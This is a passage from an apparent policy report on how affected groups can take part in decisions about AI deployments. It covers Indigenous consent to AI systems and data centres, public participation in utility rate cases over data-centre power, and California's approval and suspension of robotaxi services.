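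Several UN events in 2026 took up the same subject. In July the Expert Mechanism held a panel on AI, and the UN has published an automatic transcript. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway asked for consent to apply throughout an AI system's life. Australia's representative also endorsed FPIC and called Indigenous peoples "active partners and decision makers", but did not promise that a people could refuse a particular system.

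An article published by the United Nations (2026) in September, which gives its authors' own views, asks of every dataset "who has the power to say no". In Dialogue Earth's *AI governance must respect Indigenous peoples*, the Chadian activist Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim argues that no AI system affecting Indigenous peoples should proceed without their consent. Requiring consent is workable for a dataset of one people's songs, since the developer can leave the songs out. It is much harder for a chatbot that affects thousands of peoples, because one people's refusal would either block the chatbot for all of them or have no effect.

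### Data centres on Indigenous land

Consent is easier to apply to a data centre, which has a site and needs permits, but ratifying the ILO convention does not guarantee much. Brazil is a party to it, yet in 2025 the Anacé people complained to federal authorities that nobody had properly consulted them about a $10 billion TikTok data centre on their land. Mongabay reported in 2026 that the case had made no progress. The Anacé's leader, Roberto Anacé, said the project had already separated relatives and caused fights. This often happens when a developer seeks support from individuals before the community has decided.

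In the United States, the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have passed moratoriums on data centres, which they could do without waiting for anyone to ask for their consent. A moratorium is stronger than a right to consent because the tribe itself makes the rule, and it applies to every developer. But it covers only land under the tribe's authority, so a company can build just across the boundary and draw on the same river.

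Other peoples have agreed to projects on terms that few town councils get. The Woodland Cree First Nation in Alberta has announced plans for a 650-megawatt data centre that would use an idle power plant, and it has a 51% stake. Majority ownership can give a people more control than permit conditions would, along with a share of the profits, but it also makes the nation partly responsible for any harm to its neighbours. The Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, also in Alberta, objected publicly in January 2025 to Wonder Valley, a much larger project that it said the province had promoted without consulting it.

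Good information helps a community choose between these options before a developer arrives. In New Zealand, Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation, prepares material on the effects of very large data centres and on what tribal leaders should consider before signing an agreement. Leaders from 85 tribal nations meet every quarter as part of its work. Few other groups of potential bystanders have anything similar.

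### Whether other bystanders could use it

FPIC rests on self-determination, the right of a people to govern itself. An Indigenous people can consent to a mine much as a government would, because it had its own land and laws before the state that now issues the permits existed. Pedestrians on a robotaxi route share only a street. They have no membership or assembly, so nobody could refuse on their behalf, whereas an airport can refuse robotaxis because a single authority runs it.

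Groups that were not the first inhabitants of a place can also qualify. The Saramaka are descendants of Africans who escaped slavery in Suriname, and the Inter-American Court gave them the same protection as an Indigenous people because they had their own customs, institutions and relationship to the land. Dialogue Earth notes that free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is now also considered "best practice for local communities of all kinds". The table shows how well some other groups fit.

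| Group | Existed before the project? | Able to decide together? | What it could borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town beside a data centre | Yes | Yes, through its council | Its own protocol, paid advisers, a recorded answer, review after changes |
| Disabled people on a robotaxi route | Yes | Partly, through their own organisations | Paid advisers, a recorded reply, review after changes |
| Families whom a welfare office scores | Mostly not as a group | Not unless they organise | Paid advisers, review when the software changes |
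| Strangers whom an AI agent contacts | No | No | Almost nothing |

There is a good case for borrowing the procedure, because paid independent advice, a written answer and an agreed list of changes that would reopen the decision could help any group, with or without a claim to self-determination. A town could adopt a protocol next month that tells data centre developers whom to approach, what to disclose and how long the town will take to answer. The developer would bear most of the cost.

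Many Indigenous representatives object that extending the right to consent itself to other groups would dilute a right that Indigenous peoples spent decades winning. In 2023 the three main UN bodies on Indigenous rights asked governments to stop grouping Indigenous peoples with "local communities" in environmental treaties, since the two don't have the same rights. Once every affected group has a right to consent, officials may treat an Indigenous people as one more stakeholder and weigh its refusal against a consumer survey. Companies would also have an incentive to report any friendly meeting as consent.

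Giving every neighbourhood a veto could let objectors like those in the Boston housing study block a robotaxi service that other residents want. Indigenous peoples' claim to consent rests on more than their being affected, because states took their land and often made the decisions that did the damage.

Other communities should probably borrow the steps of the consent process used with Indigenous peoples, but not its name. A town that negotiates with a data centre developer can call the result a community agreement, and it can write a right to refuse into its own zoning code. If part of the site is also an Indigenous people's territory, the developer needs a separate process with that people, which the town's agreement cannot replace.

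## Taking part as a party before a utility commission

A town can bargain with a data centre's developer over noise and water, but it usually can't control what the project adds to electricity bills across the state. The state's public utility commission decides what private electricity companies may charge. These companies are mostly local monopolies, so households can't switch to another company's power lines. According to *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* (Duncan, Eagles and Suetake, 2026), a commission has three to seven members. Governors appoint them in most states, and voters elect them in eleven.

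Commissions work rather like courts. They must base their decisions on the evidence in the case file, called the record, so much of the skill of taking part is getting evidence into it.

### How a rate case works

The commission sets prices in a rate case. It adds up what the company needs to run its system and allows a profit, called the return on equity, on the money shareholders have invested. No law sets a formula for this percentage. If shareholders have $1.75 billion in the company, each tenth of a percentage point brings in $1.75 million a year, so the parties fight hard over it.

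1. Filing. The company asks for higher rates and submits its evidence. The commission publishes a notice and a timetable.
2. Intervention. A group that wants to be a party applies, often within a few weeks, and explains how the case affects it and why nobody else represents that interest. The commission can refuse. Anybody may send a public comment without permission.
3. Discovery. Parties send the company written questions, which it must answer. They can usually see confidential documents if they sign a promise not to disclose them, while a commenter sees the version with the black bars.
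4. Testimony. Each party's experts submit written evidence under oath, and the other parties' experts reply.
5. Cross-examination. Lawyers question the other side's witnesses at a hearing. Commenters may get a few minutes each at a separate public session.
6. Settlement. The parties often negotiate a deal and ask the commission to approve it. Commenters are not in the room.
7. Order. The commission issues a written decision with reasons drawn from the record.
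8. Appeal. A party can ask the commission to reconsider and then go to a state court, which may overturn an order that the evidence doesn't support. Commenters generally can't.

*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes how this worked in a 2006 Illinois case. Commonwealth Edison asked for a return on equity of 11.0%. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission's own staff recommended 10.19%. The commission allowed 10.045%, below even its staff's figure, and remarked on the value of the board's approach. A thousand letters about high bills would probably not have done this, because none would have given the commission a lower number and a method to defend it.

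Comments are still worth sending because they can alert a commission to a problem that no party has raised. But commissions don't always give them as much weight as testimony, and people who took an evening off to speak may feel ignored when they learn this.

### Consumer advocates

Few households could afford the lawyer and the expert that a rate case requires. During the 1970s, when energy prices were rising fast, states began creating consumer advocates to represent households. Duncan and colleagues count 44 states with at least one, plus the District of Columbia. An advocate created by a legislature has the right to take part in every case before the commission and to appeal. It doesn't answer to the commission and, unlike commissioners, doesn't have to balance customers' interests against the company's.

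Most advocates' offices are small. The average office has 18 staff and $4.2 million a year, while the average commission has 200 staff and $30 million. Some advocates therefore hire experts only for major rate cases and skip cases that affect rates less directly. They could easily skip a data centre's power contract, especially if the commission deals with it in a few weeks.

A state can also stop funding its advocate, which in practice closes the office. Georgia created its office in 1981 and stopped funding it in 2008, about fifteen years before data centres and other very large customers became a pressing issue for its commission.

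### Who gets paid to take part

Intervenor compensation covers some of the costs of groups that take part on their own behalf. In July 2026, *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026) counted thirteen states with active programmes. The Environmental Defense Fund, which published the study with the nonprofit Gridworks, is not neutral because it helps communities take part in these cases, but the study openly describes what goes wrong.

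To be eligible, a group usually has to represent customers or the public interest, not a business interest. Most states also apply two tests, one of which requires the group to show that taking part would be a real financial burden. In California, an organisation can do this by showing that each member's stake is small compared with the cost of the case, which is true of nearly any group of households.

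The other test is usefulness, often called "substantial contribution". In California, a judge reviews the record after the case to decide whether the group's work helped the commission reach its decision. The judge can cut hours spent repeating what others had said, or refuse payment on one issue and allow it on another. Minnesota is stricter. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Report to the Legislature on Operation of the Public Utilities Commission* (2026) lists six conditions, including that the commission adopted at least part of what the group argued for, so a group that loses on every point gets nothing even if its evidence was excellent.

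| State | When the money comes | Limit | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | After the case | None | Largest programme in the country, with dozens of intervenors in some cases |
| Michigan | Grant agreed beforehand, mostly paid out as costs arise | About $2.1 million a year in total | $2.14 million to five groups in 2024 |
| Minnesota | After the case | $75,000 per group in a formal contested case | $124,318 in 2024, $20,207 in 2025, nothing in the first half of 2026 |
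| Idaho | After the case | $40,000 per case, shared by all groups | Some groups trim their own claims |
| Maine | Grant agreed beforehand | None | One applicant by May 2026 |

Seven of the thirteen states agree a grant before or during the case, three pay afterwards, and three mix the two. Paying afterwards protects customers, whose bills usually fund the awards, from paying for useless work. But the group must find the money first. One organisation that often takes part in California calculated that payment arrives about 30 months after a case opens. California's commission has 75 days to decide a claim, and a state audit found that it met that deadline for 6% of claims between 2008 and 2012. Some groups borrow at 9 or 10% to cover the gap, so even a full award can leave them with a loss.

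As a result, the same experienced groups keep appearing. The audit, published in 2013, found that some of them got 90 to 100% of their revenue from these awards. That probably makes them very good at rate cases, but their income depends on the commission's opinion of their work, which is an uncomfortable position for a watchdog. One person told Westbrook and colleagues that customers about to be disconnected often still have nobody speaking for them.

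A group also risks not being paid if the company withdraws before the commission decides. In 2011 consumer groups opposed AT&T's proposed purchase of T-Mobile at California's commission, and AT&T withdrew before any decision. The commission paid the groups anyway. AT&T sued, and a state court held that groups could be paid without a final decision, but only for work that had shaped particular orders during the case. A group whose objections persuade a data centre developer to withdraw might also have trouble getting paid.

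Minnesota's figures are small partly because no large company's rate case ended in 2025 or early 2026. The programme brought in two groups that had never been compensated before, Community Power and Minnesota Interfaith Power & Light. They got $17,984 each for their joint work in a case about Xcel Energy's rates, and the commission adopted several of their recommendations. No tribal government has claimed compensation, though the law allows it. Tribes in the state have mostly taken part in cases about permits for energy infrastructure, which the programme doesn't cover.

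Michigan publishes estimates of what its grants save. In one case, two groups received about $160,000 between them, and the board that runs the programme credited them with savings of $19.6 million. The company, DTE Electric, had asked to raise household rates by 13.9% and got 6.38%. The board lists the same $19.6 million beside both groups, so adding the two figures would count the savings twice. DTE would have got less than it asked for even without the two groups, though perhaps by a smaller margin. The state's attorney general also has separate funding to argue for customers, and companies have a reason to ask for too much because, as Fremeth and colleagues note, they typically receive only a fraction of what they request.

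### Whether advocates change the decision

Fremeth and colleagues avoid that problem by looking at the returns commissions allowed, whatever the company had requested. They studied every major rate review of American electricity companies from 1980 to 2007, a total of 1,349 reviews of 186 companies. They mainly compare a state before and after it created an advocate with states that made no change over the same years.

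In one study, commissions allowed companies a return on equity 0.45 percentage points lower where there was an advocate. For the average company in 2007, this meant $7.9 million (3.7%) less operating income, and it would have saved a household about $6 a year. The effect was larger for companies that dominated their state.

The second result was worth more to households. The ratio of household rates to business rates was 0.12 lower in states with an advocate, compared with an average ratio of 1.38. For a typical household, this came to about $42 a year, or 3.6% of its bill. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from business customers, and much less from shareholders. This result is less certain than the first because it relies on California, Tennessee and Wyoming, the three states that created an advocate between 1990 and 2007.

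Companies that faced an advocate were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review in any given year. The researchers think these companies delayed requesting rate increases because they expected opposition. The delay probably helps customers when costs are rising. But allowed returns fell along with interest rates from the mid-1980s, so a company that avoided a review in those years could keep its older, higher return.

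The advocates may not have caused all of this. States tended to create them after steep rises in fuel costs, and a state that has just turned against its electricity company may appoint tougher commissioners in the same few years. The study also records only whether a state had an advocate by law, not whether the advocate turned up or what it argued.

Fremeth and colleagues tried to deal with the first problem by looking at whether each state had an ombudsman for complaints about government. Ombudsmen don't take part in rate cases, so in theory they are connected with rates only because states with ombudsmen are also more likely to have consumer advocates. This gave a larger effect, 0.83 points, but those states may also tend to have strict commissioners, which would make the estimate unreliable. A simpler version that didn't correct for companies choosing when to file gave 0.33. Advocates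 probably lower returns, but the size of the effect is much less certain than a figure like 0.45 suggests.

Political donations by electricity companies can counteract the advocate's effect. Van Orden's *Power Play* studied what happened after Congress in 2005 repealed a 1935 law that had kept many of these companies from giving company funds to political campaigns. The repeal legalised such donations in 30 states, while the other 20 had their own bans. Companies in the 30 states gave about $46,000 more a year than companies in the other 20, and their commissions allowed returns 0.4 percentage points higher, worth about $4 million a year to each company. That increase is almost exactly as large as the reduction from having an advocate.

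Van Orden's design is stronger in one respect, because Congress changed the rule for everyone at once and no state chose the timing. The 30 states might still have diverged from the other 20 for other reasons. It also seems a little unlikely that $46,000 buys $4 million by itself, so the donations may be one visible part of a closer relationship between companies and politicians. The effect was strongest where the legislature helps choose the commissioners, so a state that wants an effective advocate should look at how it picks commissioners as well as at the advocate's budget.

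Jacobs (2024), in *The Challenges of Participatory Administration*, doubts that commissions can ever be open to broad public participation. Commission cases are formal, adversarial and complicated, and the features that keep people out also protect things such as expert decisions and reasons a court can check. One person who spoke to Westbrook and colleagues loved having intervenors but complained that "it does slow everything down when the intervenors don't know the process".

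Jacobs would rather people pressed legislatures for better laws, strengthened offices that represent particular interests, and set up groups where regulators and the public can talk outside any one case. This is persuasive for rate cases, and the Fremeth study offers some support because it studied professional advocates. But somebody has to tell the advocate what people care about. Community Power and its partner were the first to raise energy justice in the Xcel case, although many professionals were already involved.

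### Data centres and everyone else's bill

A large data centre can need as much electricity as a city. The electricity company builds power stations and lines to serve it and recovers the cost over decades. If the data centre closes early or uses less than it promised, other customers may have to pay the remaining cost. Commissions have responded with large-load tariffs, which set special terms for very big customers. These terms typically include long contracts, minimum payments and fees for leaving early.

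In Ohio, customers' representatives helped to win strict terms for data centres. AEP Ohio, the electricity company that serves Columbus, proposed the terms, and the state's consumer advocate and the commission's staff signed a settlement with it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others backed a less strict proposal. In July 2025 the commission largely chose the strict version, under which big new data centres must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for new connections then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000, which suggests that much of the demand had been speculative. Because the advocate was on the electricity company's side, it is difficult to say how much the advocate's involvement affected the outcome.

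In Louisiana, Entergy wanted to build three gas power stations, mainly to serve an enormous data centre for Meta. Groups that opposed the plan as parties pointed out that the power stations would last much longer than Meta's 15-year contract. The commission still approved the plan by four votes to one in August 2025.

Party rights are useless unless the commission opens a formal case. In December 2025, Michigan's commission approved power contracts for the data centre in Saline Township whose developer had sued the township over zoning. The attorney general had asked for a contested case, but the commission did not hold one, so nobody could question the company's witnesses.

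Georgia's treatment of OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, falls somewhere between these. The $20 billion project would use up to 3,200 megawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Under rules the commission adopted in 2025, its staff review each contract with a customer that needs 100 megawatts or more, and can object if the terms don't protect existing customers from the cost. *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* (Kann, 2026) reports what happened when the staff threatened to object.

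Georgia Power filed the contract on 15 July 2026, which gave the staff 30 days to object. The day before the deadline, the staff's director told commissioners that the staff would object unless the company agreed to changes. It would have been the first objection under the new rules. The company extended the deadline the same day, and on 26 August the staff and the company signed an agreement about an hour before the new deadline.

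*Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026) describes what Georgia Power conceded. If OpenAI or another data centre ends its contract early, the company will not collect the lost revenue from other customers, and it will tell the commission within 15 days. It also promised $15 a month of "downward pressure" on the average household bill from 2029 to 2031, up from an earlier $8.50. Bills could still rise under this promise. If the average bill would otherwise have risen by $20, a $5 increase would satisfy it. The promise also depends on an estimate of what the bill would otherwise have been, and Liz Coyle of the consumer group Georgia Watch said that the benefits rest on "theoretical assumptions".

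The early-exit promise looks like a changed outcome because the company made it under the threat of an objection, but it is less clear who deserves the credit. In Winckler's *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*, a Sierra Club organiser credits the public outcry. But the staff had the power to object, and two Democrats had joined the commission in January after voters angry about their bills removed two Republicans. The commissioners never voted on the contract, and there was no formal case for residents to join. Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power's regulator for the first time* (2026) describes the contract as entirely redacted. In a rate case, a party could have asked to read it under a confidentiality agreement.

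On 15 September the commission held its regular meeting in Savannah, its first outside Atlanta in nearly 20 years, followed by a two-hour town hall. Bryan County News' *Residents question OpenAI, Georgia Power at PSC meeting* reports that the room was full. Georgia Power's representatives answered some questions, while the OpenAI officials who attended stayed silent. Residents could press for stricter rules on the next data centre, but the staff had approved this contract nearly three weeks earlier.

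In November voters gave Democrats a majority on the commission for the first time in more than 20 years. *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026) links the result to anger over rising bills. The new majority may tighten the rules, although experts in Law360's *Ga. Utility Board Likely To Tighten Rules For Data Centers* expect legal limits and slow energy planning to reduce its effect at first. Elections have probably influenced Georgia's commission more than the town hall did. Most states can't copy this, because their governors appoint the commissioners.

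California has turned to legislation, Jacobs's first suggestion. In September, Governor Newsom signed bills meant to make data centres pay for the infrastructure that serves them and bear more of the costs of wildfires (Lawrence, 2026, *California tightens oversight of data center energy use, grid costs*). A law can cover every data centre at once, so consumer groups don't have to contest the same issue in each contract. Somebody will still have to decide which power lines serve a data centre and which serve everyone, and groups with party rights will be better placed to argue about that.

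### What other bystanders can't copy

Consumer advocates can represent millions of strangers because nearly all of them want a lower bill. A bill is also a number, so an expert can testify that it should be lower, the commission can order a lower one, and a court can check the commission's reasoning. But customers' interests don't fully align, since the $42 that households gained seems to have come largely from businesses, which are customers too.

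A utility commission can address only some of the concerns that neighbours have about a data centre. Residents raise power, water, noise, transparency and the prospect of more data centres in Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center*. The county had yet to review the site plan when the commission's staff approved the power contract, according to Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*, and emitting air pollution requires a separate permit.

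Compensation has a similar limit. California's programme pays people who represent a utility's customers, so a data centre's neighbour can qualify as an electricity customer but not on the basis of noise from the cooling fans. California's commission also decides whether robotaxis may carry paying passengers, but pedestrians who cross the road in front of one are not its customers, so they have even less basis for compensation.

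Electricity companies also have to return to the commission whenever they want to raise their prices. In the years that Fremeth and colleagues studied, the average company had a rate review every 3.6 years. Each review gives an advocate another chance to use what it learned in the last one. The developer of a CV-screening program needs nobody's permission to raise its price or change its software, so an advocate for job seekers might never have a case to join.

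Discovery, a duty to give reasons and a paid expert would be useful to almost any bystander, and a legislature could attach them to any decision a public body makes. A permanent advocate is harder to copy, because a consumer advocate can nearly always argue for a lower bill without asking anyone, whereas an advocate for pedestrians would have to find out whether they want fewer robotaxis, slower ones or, like the blind neighbour who has been waiting for the service, more of them.

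## Robotaxis in California: a worked case

Two California agencies approve robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to go back to both agencies each time it expanded. Its opponents have tried public comments, formal protests, a lawsuit and new laws, so we can roughly compare what each achieved.

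### Who looks after the pedestrian

The DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The permit sets the cars' operational design domain, meaning the places, hours, speeds and weather in which they may drive. To sell driverless rides there, the company also needs the CPUC to approve its passenger safety plan. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists what a plan must cover, including how passengers will find the right car, reach a human during the ride and complain afterwards. The list hardly mentions people outside the car, except perhaps in its reference to "hostile individuals" who might threaten a passenger.

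Passengers also get a notice with a photo of the vehicle and have to consent before they ride. Pedestrians who cross in front of the same car get no notice, and nobody can ask them all for consent, so they have to rely on the DMV. But the CPUC's account of the DMV's procedure includes no stage at which the public can protest.

Cities have no veto either. When the CPUC wrote its rules for paid driverless service in 2020, cities asked it to require local approval. It refused, saying this would "create a patchwork of local regulations that could conflict with each other" (quoted by Streetsblog California). San Francisco's Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and the county's transport authority asked the CPUC to reconsider in SFMTA's *Application for Rehearing of Decision 20-11-046*. The CPUC amended the decision in 2021 but still gave cities no veto, which has been an obstacle to nearly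 every later objection.

### Six hours of comments

In December 2022 Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. Cruise, owned by General Motors, wanted to do the same throughout San Francisco. The city objected that driverless cars were stopping in traffic lanes, holding up buses and driving into emergency scenes. From January 2023 until the vote that August, its fire department logged 55 incidents in which the cars got in the way of its crews.

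The CPUC postponed the vote twice. On 10 August 2023 it heard about six hours of public comment, then approved both companies by three votes to one. The dissenting commissioner, Genevieve Shiroma, thought the CPUC did not yet know enough about the effect on emergency services. SFMTA complained afterwards that the CPUC had evidence of almost 600 cases of street interference, reported by city workers and the public, but had neither investigated them nor limited the service.

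The commissioners had a defence, because their 2020 decision did not require a company to show that its cars kept clear of fire engines. Road safety was the responsibility of the DMV, which had already given its permission. The speakers had spent six hours addressing the commissioners, but their main complaint fell under the authority of the DMV, which was not holding a hearing.

A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine responding to an emergency. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and it did. Then, on 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

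On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to a California State Assembly paper, these were its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. The DMV also accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars, because officials had not seen footage of the dragging when they first met Cruise. The company disputed this. Under the CPUC's rules, permission to sell rides lapses when the DMV suspends a company's permit, so Cruise lost its August approval within eleven weeks. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

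San Francisco had warned mainly about blocked streets and fire crews, and a human driver caused the first impact, so the collision did not really prove the city right. But the DMV took the company's cars off the road within 22 days, which months of written objections had failed to achieve.

### San Francisco goes to court

Waymo kept its permits, and San Francisco challenged the company's approval. The CPUC modified its resolution in November 2023 but let the approval stand, so the city sued, arguing that the CPUC had ignored the evidence it had about passenger and public safety.

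An appeals court ruled against the city in 2025. Judges reviewing a decision like this generally ask whether the agency followed the law and had a reasonable basis for its choice, without deciding for themselves whether the cars are safe. Such a case is therefore hard to win when the agency's own rules assign road safety to someone else.

San Francisco lost even though it was about as strong as a challenger can be, with its own lawyers, traffic engineers and incident logs. A neighbourhood group making the same argument would probably have less chance. By the time the court ruled, Waymo was already selling rides in Los Angeles. A suit against the DMV, whose job is to judge the risk, might do better, but the challenger would have to argue about engineering evidence, much of which only the company has.

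### The 2026 expansion

Companies apply to the CPUC for driverless service by filing an advice letter, a procedure the CPUC borrowed from its rules for electricity and other utilities. Utilities use these letters for changes that do not need a formal case. Waymo's latest expansion went through a lighter version of the procedure than its first application did.

1. DMV approval. On 21 November 2025 the DMV let Waymo drive in more of Northern and Southern California and use a new vehicle, the Ojai.
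2. Filing. On 28 January 2026 Waymo sent the CPUC an updated passenger safety plan. A company's first application is a "Tier 3" letter, on which the commissioners vote. An expansion is "Tier 2", so staff decide whether it fits what the commissioners have already authorised.
3. Protests. Anybody may protest or write in support within 20 days.
4. Reply. The company answers the protests.
5. Questions. Staff may ask for more information, as they did on 1 May. Waymo answered two weeks later, and the public had ten days to respond to the new material.
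6. Decision. Staff approved the expansion on 14 August, and Waymo could start selling rides the same day.

A protester can ask the commissioners to review the staff's decision. Several did so in 2024, after staff approved Waymo's move into Los Angeles, and the commissioners upheld the approval.

Staff received 29 letters of support and two protests. One protest came from the San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs the city's buses and trolleys and also regulates its taxis. Its chief executive wrote the protest in line with a board resolution. The other protest came from MTS's taxicab advisory committee. San Francisco, which had objected strongly in 2023, did not protest.

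The CPUC accepts only six grounds for a protest. A protester may argue that the company did not give proper notice, that its data or analysis contains material errors or omissions, or that the request breaks a law or a commission order. They may also argue that the same request is already before the CPUC in a formal proceeding, that it needs a formal hearing, or that it is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory. A protester may not use the last ground to reopen an earlier decision, and no protest may rest on policy objections if the company is following the CPUC's rules.

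Staff found that neither protest met any of these grounds. The table shows where each objection was supposed to go instead.

| Objection | Where staff sent it | What had happened, or happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Cars could stop on trolley tracks or block buses | The DMV | The DMV had approved the area two months before Waymo's letter opened the protest period |
| Robotaxis will put taxi drivers and small firms out of work | The CPUC's rulemaking on driverless cars | The September 2026 draft rules do not deal with it |
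| Taxis face local rules that robotaxis escape | The same rulemaking | The September draft does not deal with it |
| Cities should decide whether the service comes | The same rulemaking | The CPUC refused in 2020, and the September draft does not change that |

Staff were applying their rules correctly, and it makes sense not to reargue all of robotaxi policy each time a company adds a suburb. But MTS had a concrete worry about trolley tracks, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco when driverless cars stopped at intersections. Neither agency gave it a hearing on this.

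MTS might have done better with a narrower protest. Waymo noted in its reply that neither protester had questioned the completeness of its passenger safety plan. A car stopped on trolley tracks endangers its passengers, so MTS could have argued that the plan omitted how Waymo would get them out. Staff seem to have seen a related gap, because on 1 May they asked Waymo for its procedures on rider safety during "operational disruptions" and on children riding alone.

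The MTS protest may have prompted the staff's question about disruptions, although CPUC does not credit it. Staff asked about the people in the car, not those on the trolley behind it. Waymo's answer also covered public safety, and staff accepted it. A protester who wants to be heard in this procedure should quote the plan's required contents and identify what is missing, even if they are more worried about people other than passengers.

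### Airports can refuse, cities can't

The rulemaking is the proper place for policy objections. CPUC (2025) opened it in August 2025 and invited a range of participants, including transit agencies and consumer advocates. Organisations can join as parties, and anyone can post a comment online. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft that Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed on 4 September, shows what participation had achieved after a year.

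Three members of the public had commented, whereas in 2023 public speakers had taken six hours. All three asked for transparency about where and how the companies may operate. The draft summarises their comments in one sentence, but it does require a public map, hours, road types, weather and speeds for two programmes that had not had to publish them through the CPUC. Cities, airports and taxi workers had asked for this too, while Tesla had argued that such details could be trade secrets. Staff also reported requests from journalists, the public and local governments, so the three comments probably made little difference on their own.

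San Francisco's airport and the California Airports Council asked the CPUC to require companies to get an airport's written consent before serving it, and to publish that consent on the CPUC's website. The draft includes both provisions, although Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had opposed publication. It also requires driverless services to address the risks to passengers at airports in their safety plans.

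An airport can refuse robotaxis because it controls its own property. This gives it bargaining power, which San Francisco's airport seems to have used. Waymo's passengers there have to take the airport train to the rental car centre to meet their cars, according to 驾驶美学 (2026), in *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？*, an article on the Chinese portal Sina. A city maintains its streets, but the state makes most of the traffic rules for them.

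Cities and unions did less well on other points. Los Angeles's transport department and several unions wanted data on airport trips, which the draft does not require. Service workers' unions wanted state and local agencies to approve a company's return after a suspension. The draft instead lets CPUC staff restore the CPUC's permission once the DMV has restored its own, and gives local governments no role in the decision. Given what happened with Cruise, that is probably the most important loss, because bystanders have the most reason to be heard during a suspension.

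The draft had no legal force until the commissioners voted for it. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the CPUC was still working on the rules on 29 October, when ride-hail drivers and public employees rallied outside the agency to demand local control. The CPUC then seems to have adopted them. 驾驶美学 reports a unanimous vote on 3 December 2026. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026) reports that a company with the right permit now needs only the airport's consent and an email to the CPUC. The September draft was stricter and required a driverless service to wait for written approval from staff. Both Chinese-language articles are labelled as AI-generated, so the CPUC is the better source for the final wording.

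### The case for letting the cars in

The strongest argument for robotaxis concerns pedestrians. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's own researchers estimated that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The researchers have an obvious interest in the result, and the human benchmark depends on a correction for unreported crashes. But the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to account for all of it. A pedestrian who wants fewer robotaxis for safety reasons should at least consider what would replace them.

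Crash rates leave out much of what San Francisco complained about, though. A car that blocks a fire engine may injure nobody in traffic but delay firefighters on their way to a burning house. A city can therefore accept the crash figures and still want the power to keep the cars away from its fire stations.

Disability groups were an important part of the support in 2026, with letters from the Foundation Fighting Blindness, the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, and the National Federation of the Blind of California. Blind people cannot drive, and some report that human drivers refuse to carry their guide dogs. An approval process limited to people who fear the cars would leave blind people out. The groups' letters carried no more formal weight than the protests, however, because staff were checking only whether Waymo's plan complied with the 2020 decision.

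Some of the other supporters represented bystanders. The California Bicycle Coalition and the Silicon Valley Bicycle Coalition wrote in favour, as did Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Neither protest came from a pedestrian group, and the taxi committee represented competitors. About a dozen of the 29 letters came from chambers of commerce and similar business groups, and many of the letters described Waymo's work with the community, so the total probably reflects the company's outreach as well as public opinion. Even so, support from cyclists is evidence that bystanders are divided.

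The CPUC's worry about a patchwork of local rules is also reasonable. A ride from San Francisco to San José passes through more than a dozen cities. If each could refuse robotaxis, one council might force every car to detour, or end the service for people in the towns on either side. The companies would have to negotiate with hundreds of local governments, and the smallest would have few staff to judge the evidence. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026) already criticizes the state's slow permitting. Waymo's 2026 expansion took almost nine months from DMV approval to the first permitted paid ride, although the company took two of those months to file.

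That argument is strong against letting a city veto driving through it, but weaker against giving cities smaller powers. A city could control pick-up points or require a hearing before service starts without affecting cars that are only passing through. The airport rule works roughly this way, and the September draft extends it to more companies with little concern about rules differing between airports.

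Giving cities the power to decide would not settle the dispute either. The Minneapolis city council passed an ordinance on driverless cars, but it was vetoed. Elected officials within a city disagree about robotaxis, as cities and states do, so a council with that power might well vote to allow them.

### What made the regulators act

California's regulators have responded much faster to incidents than to public comments. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

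Nobody was hurt on Highway 101. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the DMV acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. It also cited an incident on Highway 280, where another driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The video spread widely. Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return to freeways.

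The order covered only California, but it led Waymo to pause freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

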